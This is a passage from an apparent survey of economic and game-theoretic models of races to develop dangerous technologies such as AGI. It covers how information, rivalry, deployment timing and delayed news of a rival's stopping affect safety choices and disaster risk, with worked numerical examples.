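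States gain less from cutting corners when luck matters more. When two states know they have equal ability, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.9, they choose a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10, but full safety if m is 2.

A team that is behind can also win by luck, which makes large gaps more dangerous. The disaster risks below come from solving the model at e = 0.9 with public abilities and do not appear in the paper.

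| Decisiveness (m) | Equal ability | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Close races are the most dangerous in every row except m = 2, where races between equal rivals are the safest. In that row, when the lead is 0.5, the leader takes no risk, but the laggard wins a third of the time with a version that has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard accepts this risk because its version's danger matters to it only if it wins, and it doesn't expect to win often.

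### When public information lowers the risk

When information is public, rivals who are far apart feel less pressure to compromise on safety, but rivals who are close learn that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. Public information lowers the average risk only if the first effect is larger.

In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that private information is riskier when decisiveness, m, is below 6, and public information is riskier when m is above 6. In a close race with public abilities, the two scores are nearly equal, so when m falls, extra performance improves a state's chance of winning by much less, and both states quickly become more careful. With private information, the winner's score is usually well ahead of the loser's, so a small fall in m hardly changes either state's chances, and safety recovers more slowly.

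Secrecy does not always reduce the risk much in a decisive race. At those same values, when m has no limit, the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas is about 49% with either private or public information. If ability matters more, with μ = 3, the risk is about 13% with private information and 27% with public information. The risk is lower with private information because the winner is dangerous only if both states have low ability, whereas with public information they only have to be close in ability, which is more likely.

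These comparisons treat what each rival knows as fixed. A state that could choose what to reveal would want to publish a large lead and hide a small one, so its rival might infer from silence that the lead is small. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future research. Real rivals may also see each other's capabilities only after a lag, as happens with firms' internal capabilities in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

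Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. The winner's precautions determine a share γ (gamma) of overall safety, and the loser's determine the rest. If states don't know their abilities, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 at e = 0.9 cuts the safety level they choose by 45%, unless full safety was already an easy choice. Each state takes fewer precautions because part of the benefit now goes to its rival.

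### Evidence from the Cold War

The historical cases in the paper illustrate these effects but don't test them. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The model suggests the United States might have given up if it had known it was hopelessly behind. But it had only Soviet boasts and poor intelligence to go on, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid missile programme of its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

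The United States may have hurried to build missiles before 1961 because it believed it was behind. That belief cannot explain why its force grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead.

The space race is an example of close rivals with public information. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals did not start a race.

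The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons illustrates the case of distant rivals with public information. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build a bomb but have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers. Knowing the size of the gap may have discouraged them, but the treaty also offers help with peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that broke it would risk retaliation, so we cannot isolate the effect of information in this case.

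### The most reckless rival and the number of rivals

A racer needs to know how willing its rivals are to take risks as well as how capable they are. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), that willingness decides the outcome for everyone. Each racer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. If any of them loosens its restrictions beyond an unknown limit, a catastrophe hits them all. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and looser restrictions give a racer a better chance of winning it.

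A racer that is more careful than its most reckless rival does not reduce the risk, because that rival alone determines it. The more careful racer therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival. In any equilibrium without random choices, all racers are equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless they can be.

The outcome can be dangerous even if no racer minds losing very much. Suppose two racers value winning at only a tenth of the harm of a catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09. Polborn's formula gives a 7% chance of catastrophe in a fairly indecisive contest, where technology that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time. If the same advantage wins 95% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 42%. These figures are for the safest equilibria, and racing with no restraint at all is always an equilibrium too.

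More rivals make this race safer. With ten racers instead of two, the chance of disaster falls from 7% to 3% in one case and from 42% to 21% in the other. Polborn shows that the race is most dangerous with two racers, as long as enmity is no higher than 0.5.

That contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' result for racers with no information, because the two models differ on when recklessness causes harm. In their model, a team's low safety matters only if that team wins. With more teams, each wins less often, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a racer that goes too far causes a catastrophe whether or not it would have won, so extra rivals barely reduce the expected harm from recklessness. They do reduce the benefit, since a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat all of them.

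A newer model co-written by Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In it, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more of them go to speed and fewer to safety, which raises the risk. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI. Staying out would not protect a firm from a rival's disaster, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

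Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, they can make development safer when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as speed.

### Why a close race can be dangerous in one model and safer in another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equal teams whose abilities are public are certain to cause a disaster. In the earlier example of the three-level model at e = 0.9, by contrast, the overall disaster risk was about 41% with a gap between the teams and 7% in a tie.

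In both models, a racer that knows more can reach the same performance at less risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that gains 0.1 in ability can keep its score and raise its safety by 0.1. But when abilities are public, the laggard never builds anything, so its improvement doesn't make any system safer. Instead, the leader gives up safety to stay ahead of a stronger rival.

In the three-level model, a laggard can deploy, and in that example its attempts cause most of the danger. Catching up makes those attempts much safer. Proposition 2 gives conditions under which this gain in safety outweighs the temptation to cut corners in a tie. That temptation is weak in the example because full deployment hardly raises the chance of winning.

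The race with m = 2 has the same pattern. Cutting corners gains a racer little, the laggard sometimes wins, and the race is safest when the rivals are equal. So the disagreement is more about how much a racer can gain by giving up safety, and whether a laggard's own technology can cause the disaster, than about close races in general.

Waiting also matters because tied racers in the three-level model can hold back and still win later, whereas holding back in the single-choice models makes a racer more likely to lose.

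### Sharing findings instead of positions

Telling a rival how far one has progressed is different from sharing the knowledge itself. Gan (2026) studies knowledge sharing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

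Three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison shows how competition works in the model but doesn't estimate how large the danger is.

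If every lab published all its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so working faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would bear the full danger that its work added. In practice, as Gan notes, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

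The three-level model is a reason to be cautious about this result. In that model, sharing all knowledge produces a permanent tie, and in the earlier example with e = 0.3, a tie still carried an overall disaster risk of 8.7%.

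## First-mover advantage against the value of waiting

The single-choice models cover how much safety a racer gives up, but not when it deploys. Waiting usually lowers the risk of disaster, but it also has drawbacks. One is that a rival may deploy first, but there are others, so even an actor with no rival would not wait forever.

### One actor and no rival

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when a single actor should deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The model counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, 2.5% of them die each year, so they have 40 years left on average. If deployment succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Safety research cuts the risk of failure by a fixed proportion each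 year.

On these assumptions, deploying immediately at a 50% risk gives people 700 more years of life on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever deploys. Bostrom therefore likens the decision to risky surgery for a fatal illness, where a patient may still benefit from waiting for a safer operation, but not for too long.

Let p be the current risk of disaster and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m0 be today's death rate and m1 the death rate after a successful deployment. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if

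rp > m0(1 − p) − m1

The left side is how much another year of research reduces the risk. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a successful deployment, minus a small amount for the year of life gained by waiting.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, which makes r about 0.051. At first, waiting another year lowers the risk by 2.6 percentage points, while the loss from waiting is equivalent to 1.2 points. The yearly reduction shrinks as the risk falls, and it equals the loss after 8.8 years, when the risk is about 32%. Deploying then gives an expected 774 years of life. Waiting for 40 years would cut the risk to 6%, but 63% of the people alive today would die before deployment, and expected life would drop to about 507 years.

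Bostrom's formula gives these results for other rates of progress, again starting from a 50% risk:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

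The result also depends on how people value the future. If they discount future years by 3% a year, the best delay in the 5% case rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years, because the later centuries of extra life count for less. If life after a successful deployment is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 5.7 years.

The most important assumption is that the harm from delay is ordinary deaths. An actor that cared only about humanity's survival might instead face a 0.1% chance per year of some other fatal catastrophe while it waited. With the same starting risk, falling by 5% a year, that actor would wait about 64 years and deploy at a risk of about 2%. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to later work and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

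### Moving quickly, then pausing

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before AGI is ready to deploy from any deliberate pause afterwards. Researchers can make only moderate progress on safety until they have the finished system, which they can then examine directly and use to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that progress will then be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that.

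The best pause is then often a few months or a few years. It can even be worth speeding up the earlier phase so that researchers reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Testing works better than pausing for a fixed time. In another version, the actor does not know how dangerous the system is, and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The actor deploys early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

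Developing a technology quickly and then pausing briefly to make it safer works only if the developer can still pause at that point. A leader can use its lead to take extra precautions, but in a close race that lead is short. Bostrom estimates the current lead in AI at a few months. If safety improved by only 5% a year, a six-month pause would reduce a 50% risk to about 49%. If having the finished system allowed researchers to halve the risk in six months, the same pause would reduce it to 25%. The case for speed followed by a short pause therefore depends heavily on the assumption that safety research will progress much faster once the system is finished.

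### How preemption uses up the gain from waiting

Competition can make both sides deploy earlier than either would alone. Suppose two firms can launch the same product. Launching costs $140 million in year 1, falling by $10 million a year to $50 million in year 10. The first firm to launch wins a market worth $100 million, and the other gets nothing.

A firm with no rival would wait until year 10 and make $50 million. If both firms plan to launch then, each has an even chance of being first and expects $25 million. But one of them could launch in year 9 and make $40 million for certain. Its rival would then want to launch before that, and so on. If the firms can move at any moment, this continues until year 5, when launching costs as much as the market is worth and neither firm gains anything from being first.

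Economists call moving early to beat a rival preemption, and Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) is a classic treatment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarizes this literature as finding that competition brings the launch forward until the first and second movers have equal payoffs.

### A race with a shared loss

Tan adds the risk of a shared disaster to a model of a preemption race, with AGI as the main case. In investment theory, uncertainty is usually a reason to delay, because a firm that cannot undo an investment may want to see how things develop first. Being able to do so, known as the "option to wait", is itself valuable. Tan cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which enough uncertainty makes two rivals both hold back. Tan argues that the option is worth very little in a race for AGI because the winner takes nearly everything.

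In the model, the first racer to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π (pi), the technology is safe and produces a value V, of which the second racer gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster, and each racer loses D. More time for safety research raises π. The expected payoffs are:

- **Going first:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- **Going second:** SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. It cancels when we set the payoffs equal, which leaves the value at which a racer starts to prefer going first:

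V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. A second threshold, the survival threshold, is the value at which going first brings an expected gain rather than a loss:

V = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Only the survival threshold depends on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a racer expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

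An invented example with π = 0.8, I = 10 and S = 0 shows the effect of increasing D. The payoffs in the table are for V = 25.

| Shared loss D | Going first | Going second | Values of V in the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 100 | −10 | −20 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 400 | −70 | −80 | 12.5 to 112.5 |

Going first is better by 10 in every row, so racers deploy once V passes 12.5, however large the disaster (D) is. But a larger D raises the V needed to make deployment worth the risk. This widens the region where racers deploy at an expected loss, without causing any additional deployments.

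Even the survival threshold is too low for the two racers combined, because the first mover ignores the other's loss. At V = 50 and D = 100, the first mover expects to gain 10 and the other racer expects to lose 20. Deployment would benefit them overall only if V were above 62.5.

Racers have a stronger incentive to preempt because the winner takes nearly all of the prize. If the second racer received 20% of the value, the preemption threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to about 21.

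Tan does not calculate the value of the option to wait. V changes randomly over time in the model, but the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment, so the randomness does not affect them. Tan also judges that the present race for AGI is inside the suicide region, while acknowledging that nobody can observe D or π in practice.

### When the shared loss does not cancel

D cancels because Tan compares going first with going second, and somebody deploys in both cases. It would no longer cancel if waiting could mean that nobody deploys.

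Take the same example with V = 25 and D = 100. Suppose that both racers receive 0 if neither deploys, and that if both try to deploy, a coin toss decides who goes first and pays the cost. A racer's expected payoff is then:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Racer waits** | 0 | −20 |
| **Racer deploys** | −10 | −15 |

If the rival deploys, a racer does 5 better by deploying than by waiting, whatever the value of D. If the rival waits, deploying changes the racer's payoff by 10 − 0.2D, so waiting is better when D is above 50. At D = 100, each racer does best to copy the other, so mutual waiting and mutual deployment are both equilibria. If D were below 50, mutual deployment would be the only equilibrium.

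Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. The claim that D has no effect therefore applies only if a racer believes its own restraint will not slow the other down.

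Preemption can produce this belief. Suppose both racers wait at V = 25 but know that V will keep rising. Somewhere above 37.5, deployment will be worthwhile even for a racer whose rival is waiting. Each racer therefore expects the other to deploy eventually and wants to deploy just before it does. As in the example of the two firms, both keep moving their planned dates earlier, and restraint breaks down. Restraint is more secure if V is unlikely ever to rise that far. This is more plausible when D is larger, because a larger D raises the V at which deployment becomes worthwhile.

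Tan accepts that the size of a disaster, D, matters in nuclear deterrence. A state can preserve the peace by not striking first, so it compares the risk of nuclear war with a payoff of about zero. Setting S = 0 in the survival threshold gives the required gain from a successful strike, [I + (1 − π)D] / π, which rises with D.

In the three-level model, too, a higher risk of disaster makes a tied racer less likely to deploy while its rival waits.

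Even when somebody is certain to deploy, D cancels out of the choice between going first and second only if both racers are equally safe. Suppose a racer thinks its own technology has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. At V = 25 and D = 100, it expects to lose 10 by going first and 30 by going second. The advantage of going first is therefore 20, compared with 10 if the two were equally safe. Tan calls the extra 10 the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference in safety, so a larger disaster now gives the racer more reason to hurry. Here, it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

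A racer that knew it was the less safe one would instead let its rival go first, because with the percentages reversed, it would expect to lose 22.5 by going first and 20 by going second. But both racers may think they are the safer one. Tan finds such reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, who have presented their own projects as a safeguard against less careful rivals.

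### Deploying too early to secure a market

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the harm differently. Two firms each have an AI technology that may be unsafe. An accident harms society as a whole, but a firm that deployed the unsafe technology pays for only part of that harm, and a firm that waited pays nothing. The firms can also recover from an accident and learn from it.

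Each firm can deploy in the first of two periods or wait. If it deploys, it finds out whether its technology is safe, and withdraws it if it is unsafe. If it waits, it can test the technology privately, but the test may miss a danger. A safe technology earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it L in liability. Firms that deploy together split the earnings and the liability equally.

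A firm that deploys first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives, provided its technology proves safe. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage. The early firm collects data from its users, its own AI may speed up its research, and its customers may find it costly to switch.

Suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, L = 1 and testing catches every danger. A firm that deploys alone in the first period expects to lose 0.10 in that period (0.45 − 0.55). If both deploy, each expects to lose 0.05. The firms would learn nothing from early deployment that testing would not show them, so their combined payoff is highest if both wait.

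Now suppose that a first mover keeps 74% of the market. If both technologies are safe, moving first raises a firm's share from 50% to 74%, and keeping up with an early rival raises it from 26% to 50%. Either way, deploying early is worth an extra 0.24. The chance that this happens is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)

where λ (lambda) is the chance that one technology is unsafe, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0, the safety of one reveals nothing about the other. At ρ = 1, they are either both safe or both unsafe.

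| Correlation | Both safe | Expected gain from deploying early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.049 | both wait |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.078 | both wait, or both deploy early |
| 1 | 45% | 0.108 | both deploy early |

Firms have more reason to deploy early when the safety of their technologies is correlated. Early deployment gains a firm market share only if its rival's technology is also safe. If the rival's technology turns out to be unsafe, the firm gets the whole market regardless of when it deployed. Correlation makes it more likely that a firm with a safe technology has a rival with one too. Choi and colleagues expect strong correlation in AI because developers adapt many systems from a small number of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can pass on the same flaws.

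In the middle row, a firm would wait if it expected its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to deploy, it deploys too, to protect its market share and because the two firms then split the expected first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out". Each firm earns 0.05 less than if both had waited, as in the last row.

### Waiting to learn from a rival

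Competition can also cause too little early deployment. If testing is unreliable, deploying a technology may be the only way to be certain about it, and each firm would prefer the other to take that risk.

Suppose the two technologies are perfectly correlated and have a 60% chance of being unsafe. Testing catches 75% of dangers, a first mover keeps 60% of the market, and L is still 1. A firm's expected profit over the two periods is:

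| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| **Firm deploys early** | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither deploys early. Each then earns 0.07, although each would earn 0.10 if both deployed early. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here self-interest leads the firms to too much caution rather than too little.

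The firms are too cautious only from their own point of view. Suppose that a safe technology is worth as much to consumers as to the firms. In this example, society would prefer both firms to wait if the total harm from an accident were more than about 2.4 times what one firm can earn in a period. More generally, Choi and colleagues find that if the potential harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, early deployment by either firm is bad for society, so the reluctance that costs the firms money protects everyone else.

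Higher correlation makes a rival's experience more informative and so strengthens the incentive to wait. Choi and colleagues compare many cases in which L = 1 and both periods count equally. Where first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, higher correlation makes this problem more likely. It generally also makes deploying too little more likely where that is the problem, although this effect can reverse if waiting becomes better for the firms as a group.

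A firm may wait for its rival to deploy first even if the safety of their technologies is uncorrelated. If the rival deploys and its technology proves unsafe, the rival leaves the market. The firm learns nothing about its own technology but may have all the customers to itself.

### When rivalry speeds deployment and when it delays it

Whether the first-mover advantage outweighs the value of waiting can depend on how much of the market is left for the second mover. In the last example, neither firm deploys early if the first mover keeps less than about 67% of the market. Between 67% and 75%, one firm deploys early while the other waits to learn from it. Above 75%, both deploy early, because what a firm would learn by waiting is no longer worth the customers it would lose.

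It also matters who suffers from an accident. Keep the first mover's share at 60%, but suppose that the two firms always split the cost of an accident equally, even if only one of them deployed. The expected profits become:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| **Firm deploys early** | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Each firm now does better by deploying early, whether its rival deploys early or waits. A firm that waits no longer avoids the harm from its rival's accident, and a firm that deploys alone bears only half the harm from its own. Sharing the harm therefore leads two firms that would have waited to deploy early, even though the technology is no safer than before.

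Learning from a rival also requires an accident that others can survive and respond to. The second mover can't use the lessons of a disaster that ends the race, and if the winner takes everything, it sees a rival's success too late to learn from it. Choi and colleagues suggest that their model could also apply to self-driving cars. Waiting is more attractive there because one company's crash harms a limited number of people, the company can withdraw its cars, and a competitor with similar technology can study what went wrong before launching its own.

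## Races in which danger grows with capability

In these timing models, firms decide when to launch a technology that already exists. If the technology has no final level of capability and building it is itself dangerous, racers instead have to decide how fast to develop it or when to stop.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this decision in two 2026 papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume, and the danger lasts until safety research catches up with what they have built. In both models, a disaster costs the firms all their future profits, and they ignore any harm to others.

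### When a firm should stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed until each stops, so a firm's technology level equals the time it has spent developing. Its profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet) depends on the frontier, which is the level of the more advanced firm. It rises or stays the same as the frontier advances. If one firm stops and the other continues, the danger continues too.

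We can picture a hidden threshold that triggers a disaster when the frontier crosses it. For AI, the threshold might be the point at which a system can rapidly improve itself or help someone build a deadly pathogen. Firms that stop short of it can safely keep using what they have built.

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped, and the firm is deciding whether to stop too. Let π be the firm's current profit per unit of time, r its discount rate, and λ the hazard rate. If it stops now, it earns π forever, which is worth π/r today.

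If it develops for a short time h and then stops, its profit grows by a fraction kh, where k is the proportional gain from further development. It also loses everything with probability λh. The profit it earns in the meantime exactly makes up for receiving the later profits a little later. Continuing therefore changes the firm's value by

(π/r) × (k − λ) × h

So the firm should continue as long as k is greater than λ. For example, if another month of development would raise its profit by 2%, it should continue if the risk of disaster is 1% but stop if the risk is 3%. Its patience does not affect the choice, because it is weighing a larger stream of future profits against the chance of losing the whole stream.

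### A floor and a ceiling for the frontier

The gain k depends on how far the rival has got. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm at level x, with a rival at level y, earns a profit proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

The first factor is the technology's value, and the rest is the firm's market share. A larger γ (gamma) means a lead wins more of the market. The proportional gain is k = β + γ × (the rival's share), because the firm can take only customers that its rival still has.

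Let β = 0.3 and γ = 1, and let the hazard rate be 0.2e^(0.4t) when the frontier is at t. When the firms are level, each has half the market, so k = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The hazard rate reaches 0.8 at t = 3.47. This is the ceiling, where a firm would stop if it always assumed its rival would stay at its current level. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects every advance to win customers when its rival is advancing too. Since even this firm would stop at the ceiling, no firm has a good reason to go past it.

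The floor is t = 1.91, the point at which a monopolist stops. A monopolist here is a firm whose rival never left level 0. It stops there because the rival's share is small, which leaves less for the monopolist to take.

Two firms that could commit to stopping together would stop even earlier. Their shares would stay at one half, so further development would raise their profits only at the rate β = 0.3. They would therefore stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3, at t = 1.01.

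Adding up the hazard along the way gives the chance of disaster before each stopping point. These percentages are not in the paper.

| | Technology level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

In every equilibrium of this example, both firms stop at the ceiling. Each would be worth about 45% more at the start of the race if they could agree to stop at 1.01. But at that point a firm whose rival had stopped would face a gain of 0.8 and a hazard rate of only 0.3, so it would carry on.

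Rivalry pushes the ceiling less far above the floor in another example, where the firms sell the same product and technology lowers their costs. With one set of values, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59. A higher hazard rate lowers both. So does a larger market, because firms that already earn good margins gain proportionally less from cutting costs further.

### Why nobody passes the ceiling

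When each firm sees at once whether the other has stopped, the frontier never passes the ceiling in any equilibrium. The proof works backwards from a frontier that has just reached it:

1. Suppose that one firm has already stopped. The other's gain from continuing is no greater than the hazard rate, and any further progress makes the comparison worse. It stops immediately.
2. Suppose that both firms are still developing. If one of them stops, the other sees this and stops too, for the reason in step 1. The danger ends, and neither firm falls behind.
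3. Suppose that a firm continues instead. The best it can hope for is that its rival freezes at the ceiling and the danger ends as soon as it stops itself. Even then it would have done better to stop at the ceiling. In reality the rival may advance further, which would lower the firm's profit and could prolong the danger.

Each firm therefore prefers to stop at the ceiling, and the same reasoning applies to more than two firms. This reasoning requires that a rival's progress never lowers a firm's proportional gain. That condition holds in the market-share example because a stronger rival has more customers to lose.

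The floor follows from the same assumption. The last firm still developing has a rival at level 0 or above, so it gains at least as much from continuing as the monopolist would. The firms also cannot stop together below the ceiling, because either would do better by continuing alone after the other stops.

They can, however, stop one after the other below the ceiling. In the market-share example, this happens when γ is above about 1.8 and one firm is expected to stop first. That firm stops early, which lets its rival get well ahead. The rival then has fewer customers left to win, so it stops sooner too.

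Below the ceiling, a firm that is level with its rival wants to continue even if the rival stops, but above it, each firm wants to stop if the other will. *Racing to Ruin* cites a similar position from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

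### When news of a stop arrives late

Step 2 of the proof fails if the rival does not notice that a firm has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* therefore adds a random delay, averaging 1/ω (omega), before each firm learns that the other has stopped. Until the news arrives, a firm cannot tell whether its rival has stopped or is still developing.

A firm that stops first loses profit during the delay because its rival keeps advancing, and it remains exposed to the danger.

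The paper's numerical example shows how much this matters. A firm's profit is e^(αx − βy), where x is its own level, y is its rival's, and α measures how fast the firm's own progress raises its profit. This α is not the chance of moving up a level in the three-level model. Let α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and λ = 1. (These values break one of the paper's conditions, r > α − β, but the calculations below do not need it.) If time is in years, the disaster would come after one year on average in a race that never stopped.

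The gain of 0.5 is below the hazard rate from the start, so the ceiling is zero, and both firms would like to stop together immediately. For each unit of current profit, a firm's value is:

- **Both stop now:** 1/r = 10
- **Both race forever:** 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18
- **The firm stops but its rival never does:** 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74

If the rival stops when it notices, stopping first is worth

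0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

The second term is the extra value of a safe future, reduced because it comes late and may not come at all. Stopping second means continuing to race after a rival has stopped, then stopping as soon as one learns that it has.

| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |
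| 1 week | 9.77 | 9.90 |

Stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing forever when the average delay is 15 years. If the delay is longer, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to race until a disaster happens. If it is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless a disaster happens first.

In general, the delay at which stopping first becomes worthwhile is (λ − α + β)/(rα). A more dangerous technology allows a longer delay because continuing to race is worth less. With a hazard rate of 0.55 instead of 1, the limit in the example falls from 15 years to six.

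### The wish to stop second

Even when stopping first is better for a firm than racing forever, each firm would rather the other stopped first. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which delay harms both sides but each keeps waiting for the other to give in.

Firms hold out for less time when news arrives faster. If news takes a week to arrive on average, stopping second is worth only 0.14 more than stopping first. Each firm loses value at a rate of about 7.5 per year while both keep racing, so a gain of 0.14 justifies holding out for only about a week.

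The paper proves a general version of this. Once news travels fast enough, the expected distance by which the frontier passes the ceiling is of order 1/ω, meaning that it shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the average delay. In the example, the bound is

1/ω + 13.6/(ω − 18.3)

for ω above 18.3. With a delay of one week (ω = 52), the firms pass the ceiling by at most about five months on average, and the chance of disaster is at most 34%. With a delay of one day, the limits are about 15 days and 4%. These are worst cases over all equilibria. The firms could also both stop at the start, which is an equilibrium however slowly news travels.

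### A rival that may never stop

Waiting for a rival to stop makes sense only if the rival might stop. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm believes its rival is rational with probability p and will otherwise never stop.

In the same example with an average delay of two years, stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational, and stopping second is worth 5.45. If the rival will never stop, a firm that stops gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44.

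Suppose that rational firms plan to stop together today. A firm could instead race on until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. Against a rational rival, stopping today is worth 10 − 5.45 = 4.55 more than waiting for confirmation. The firm therefore stops if

4.55p ≥ 0.44(1 − p)

so p must be at least 8.7%.

Stopping first, with no plan to stop together, requires more trust. If the rival is rational, the firm gains 3.24 − 1.18 = 2.07 over racing forever, so p must be at least 17.4%. This gives three zones:

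- **Below 8.7%:** no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Between 8.7% and 17.4%:** rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- **Above 17.4%:** racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms might still hold out against each other forever, but the chance of this is at most 24% at p = 30% and 4% at p = 50%.

These thresholds are low because racing against an unstoppable rival is already worth very little, so a firm loses little by mistakenly trusting one. But if the rival really is unstoppable, a disaster is certain in every zone, even if the firm trusts it.

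Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can at first make cooperation harder. If p is about 8.3%, rational firms can stop together when the average delay in learning this is longer than 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, a firm loses little by racing on until it finds out whether its rival has stopped. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops, and racing forever is the only equilibrium. Racing forever is ruled out only when the delay falls below about seven months, because stopping first then becomes attractive enough.

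### When safety research can catch up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can stop development and later restart it. At every moment, they freely choose a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Once the frontier is above it, the hazard rate rises or stays the same as the distance grows, and a pause removes the danger only when the threshold catches up.

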